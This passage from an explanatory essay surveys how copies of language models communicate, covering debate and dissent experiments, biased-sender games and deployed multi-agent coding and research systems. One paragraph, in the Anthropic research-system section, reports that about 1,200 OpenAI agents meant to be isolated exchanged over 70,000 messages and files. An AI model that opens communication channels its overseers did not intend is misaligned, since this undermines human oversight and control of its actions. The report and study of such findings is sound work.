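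In their tests on ordinary exam questions, Ramesh and Li only had different models communicate. They explain that two copies with the same prompt would have identical activations, so passing an activation between them would convey nothing. It wouldn't save the receiving copy any work either, because that copy has to compute the same activations to read its own prompt. A written conclusion from an exact copy can at least save the receiver the reasoning behind it.

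Activations have practical drawbacks too. People can't read them, so it's hard to check what the copies have sent each other, and most commercial services don't give users access to them.

### Copies told to disagree

Copies with the same goal can still have different roles. Li and colleagues told some members of their groups of four to dissent. On the three tasks, one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 0% without dissenters to 36.1% with two or three. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% without dissenters, but only 30.6% with one. Assigning a dissenter may help a group that tends to agree too soon, but it can reduce accuracy in a group whose members already share their facts.

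### Senders with a bias

Roles can also give copies conflicting interests, as in Crawford and Sobel's game. A direct test would use copies of one model as sender and receiver, with a known difference between their interests. The closest experiment is still the one by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, which used a statistical procedure as the receiver.

For each bias, the table compares how much information the models disclosed with how much is disclosed in the most informative equilibrium. It measures information as a share of what an exact report would convey. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

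| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |

The models disclosed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but the decline was far smaller than in equilibrium. They mostly reported the fact plus the bias. At a bias of 0.12, a receiver that took every report at face value would therefore have an average squared error of about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium and 0.083 without any message.

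The amount of information extracted from a message also depends on the receiver. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages after a hint about the number of intervals. The first version of the statistical receiver used the first number in each message as the report, so it took the 7 in the label "Interval 7" as a value and extracted 17% of the possible information. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the receiver, it extracted 54% from the same messages. A copy of GPT-5.5 would probably have understood the intervals without such a correction, but the experiment did not include one as a receiver.

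*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which people also disclosed more in such games than the equilibrium predicts. Human receivers often trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. If copies do the same, the exaggeration will benefit the sender, because a trusting copy would not subtract the bias as the statistical receiver did.

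## What deployed systems of many copies show

Some developers now run dozens or hundreds of copies on one job, and a few have described in detail how the copies work together. These jobs are much longer and messier than the tasks in experiments so far. But the developers are reporting on their own products, and none ran the same copies on the same job without messages as a control. Their accounts show what copies write to each other and what goes wrong, but not how much the messages help.

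### Sixteen copies and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the kernel, or core, of Linux.

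The agents had the same weights and shared a code repository. Each session began with an empty context, so whatever a copy read or tried stayed private unless the copy recorded it in the repository. The agents had no other way to communicate, and no lead agent assigned the work.

To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that manages the repository, forced the second to pick another. Such a file conveys only the agent's choice, but it isn't cheap talk, because Git enforces the claim. The agents also kept progress notes and, when stuck, often listed the approaches that had failed. These lists can save a later copy a lot of work, since it has the same weights and is likely to think of the same approaches.

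This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and there were enough problems for everyone. But building the kernel was one big task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Telling each other about the bug would have been redundant, because they had all found it. If one agent had claimed the bug, the others would have stopped overwriting the fix, but they would have had nothing to do until it was ready.

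Carlini solved this by changing the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel still failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by compiling more files with GCC. Because the selection was random, agents found different bugs in different files.

Suppose 20 files trigger bugs and each agent's compiler handles a random 10% of all files. Each agent then gets two of the 20 on average, and two agents share none of them 82% of the time. The random selection broke the symmetry between the copies, and these agents didn't have to tell each other which files they had drawn, unlike the copies that announced jobs at random.

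Some pairs of files failed together even though each worked alone, much like the private facts that are uninformative until combined. A random 10% of the files contains both files of a given pair only 1% of the time, so Carlini had to add a method that searches for such pairs systematically.

Copies that share a repository can still miss what is already in it. Carlini notes that code written by language models often duplicates existing functions, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Other agents worked on speed, documentation and the overall design. The sessions read 2 billion tokens in total and wrote 140 million, or about 14 tokens read for each one written. Part of that reading was necessary because each session started without the previous copy's context.

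Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes an outside review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who found the compiler closer to a "competent textbook implementation" than to an experiment. The review doesn't show how far a single agent would have got with the same budget, which Carlini did not test.

### Hundreds of agents in a tree

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had less success with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's attempt to have agents build a web browser from scratch. At first, all the agents had equal status and recorded their work in one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three.

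If an agent needs the lock for a fraction f of the time it spends on a task, any number of agents can complete at most 1/f times as many tasks as one agent. We would expect the output of two or three agents if each needed the lock for between a third and a half of its time. Carlini's agents locked individual tasks rather than a file they all needed, so they rarely had to wait for each other. This probably explains much of the difference, although the models and projects also differed.

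Cursor then let agents write to the file without a lock, as long as it hadn't changed since they last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They could see what the others were doing, but that didn't determine which of them should do the hard parts.

*Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes the design that worked, which has planners and workers. A planner divides up its part of the project and can appoint further planners below it. A worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single report of what it did, what it found, where it departed from the plan and any concerns. Planners therefore send choices down the tree and receive facts they didn't already have. The system reached about 1,000 saved changes an hour, and a Cursor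 engineer told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at its peak. The agents may not all have been copies of one model, because Cursor came to choose the best model for each role.

Cursor's agents had the same problem as Carlini's did with the kernel. When every change had to leave the whole program free of errors, many agents tried to fix the same small error and interfered with each other. Lin found it better to tolerate a few errors, which agents elsewhere in the tree soon fixed.

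Limited context windows are one reason to use a tree. If 2,000 workers each write a 500-token report, the reports total a million tokens, and a planner with room for 200,000 can read only 400 of them. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the data processing inequality to show that without such a limit, a single reader of all the messages would do at least as well as a tree. Each extra level can lose information. In their model of yes-or-no reports, a report's margin is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, and every transmission multiplies this margin by γ. A report that is right 80% of the time has a margin of 0.6. If γ is 0.9, two transmissions reduce the margin to 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486, and the report that arrives is right only 74% of the time.

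### What a lead agent tells its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that people use to research questions on the web. A lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which search in parallel. In the version that Anthropic evaluated, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of each other but not of the lead.

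The lead agent has the user's question and the overall plan, and each subagent has its own search results. The lead sends each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent sends back a summary of what it found.

Anthropic first let the lead agent give subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A precise brief has much the same effect as Carlini's random selection of files, because it gives each copy a different context and so leads it to do different work. In Anthropic's system, the brief had to do this from the start because the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other and the lead agent couldn't redirect them during a search.

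Condensing the findings can also lose information, so Anthropic suggests that subagents save long results, such as code or reports, in files and send the lead only a reference. The lead can then open the original if it needs more than a summary.

On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

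However, the team probably also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents find hard-to-locate information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

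As in the debate experiments, we would need a comparison at equal computation to separate the effect of using more tokens from the effect of dividing the work. The 80% figure can't separate them because it is a correlation on one benchmark, and the other 20% doesn't measure what communication adds. Separate contexts may still be necessary to use so many tokens well, because a single agent eventually fills its context window.

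Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding was less suitable for such teams, because its parts depend more on each other and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. The later coding projects avoided much of this problem by arranging the work so that agents rarely had to communicate.

Agents with separate contexts may communicate even when their developer intends to isolate them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), conducted for the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

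### Where splitting the work pays

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the controlled comparison that the developers' reports lack. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools and prompts, and ran each as a single agent and in four team designs. In one design, the agents worked independently and the software joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated each other, or did both. The agents in each team ran the same model.

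The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst team designs scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
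| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The small differences for command-line tasks and software repair are uncertain, because each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

Agents had more to tell each other in the financial tasks than in the Minecraft planning tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent read the news and regulatory developments, another read company filings, and a third looked at operations, so each had facts that the others lacked. A coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup took no time and everyone could already see the inventory. Their reports were redundant and used up tokens that the team needed for planning.

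Kim and colleagues also estimated how much the exchange reduced the agents' uncertainty about the task. In the financial tasks, the reduction averaged 1.4 bits in successful runs and 0.4 bits in failed ones. These estimates are indirect, and a team that is already doing well may find it easier to exchange useful facts. Still, few studies have tried to apply the measure from information theory to agents at work.

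The independent teams come close to a control group without messages. Across all six benchmarks, they succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for teams that debated, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, and 46.6% for the single agent. On average, communication made up for the harm of splitting the task but gave almost no advantage over one agent. The independent teams are a weak control, though, because nobody compared their answers or took a vote.

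According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks. But the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it appears, because there are only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark are not independent. Office tasks are also a partial exception, because debate helped slightly even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

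Coordination takes more turns as teams grow. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while a debating team needed 26.1. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and predict 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, with a fixed token budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. This limit isn't firm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in one test. Their account of the budgets is also hard to follow, because they describe total tokens as equal but write that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many.

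*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies agents building web applications and finds that token use per agent is lowest with about eight agents. But total token use keeps rising as agents join, and each agent may use fewer tokens simply because it does less of the work.

Cursor could go far beyond these numbers partly because its budget grew with the number of agents, and partly because most of its agents never talked to each other. Sixteen agents that all talk to one another form 120 pairs, but a tree connects them with 15 links. With 2,000 agents, there are 1,999,000 pairs, but a tree needs only 1,999 links.
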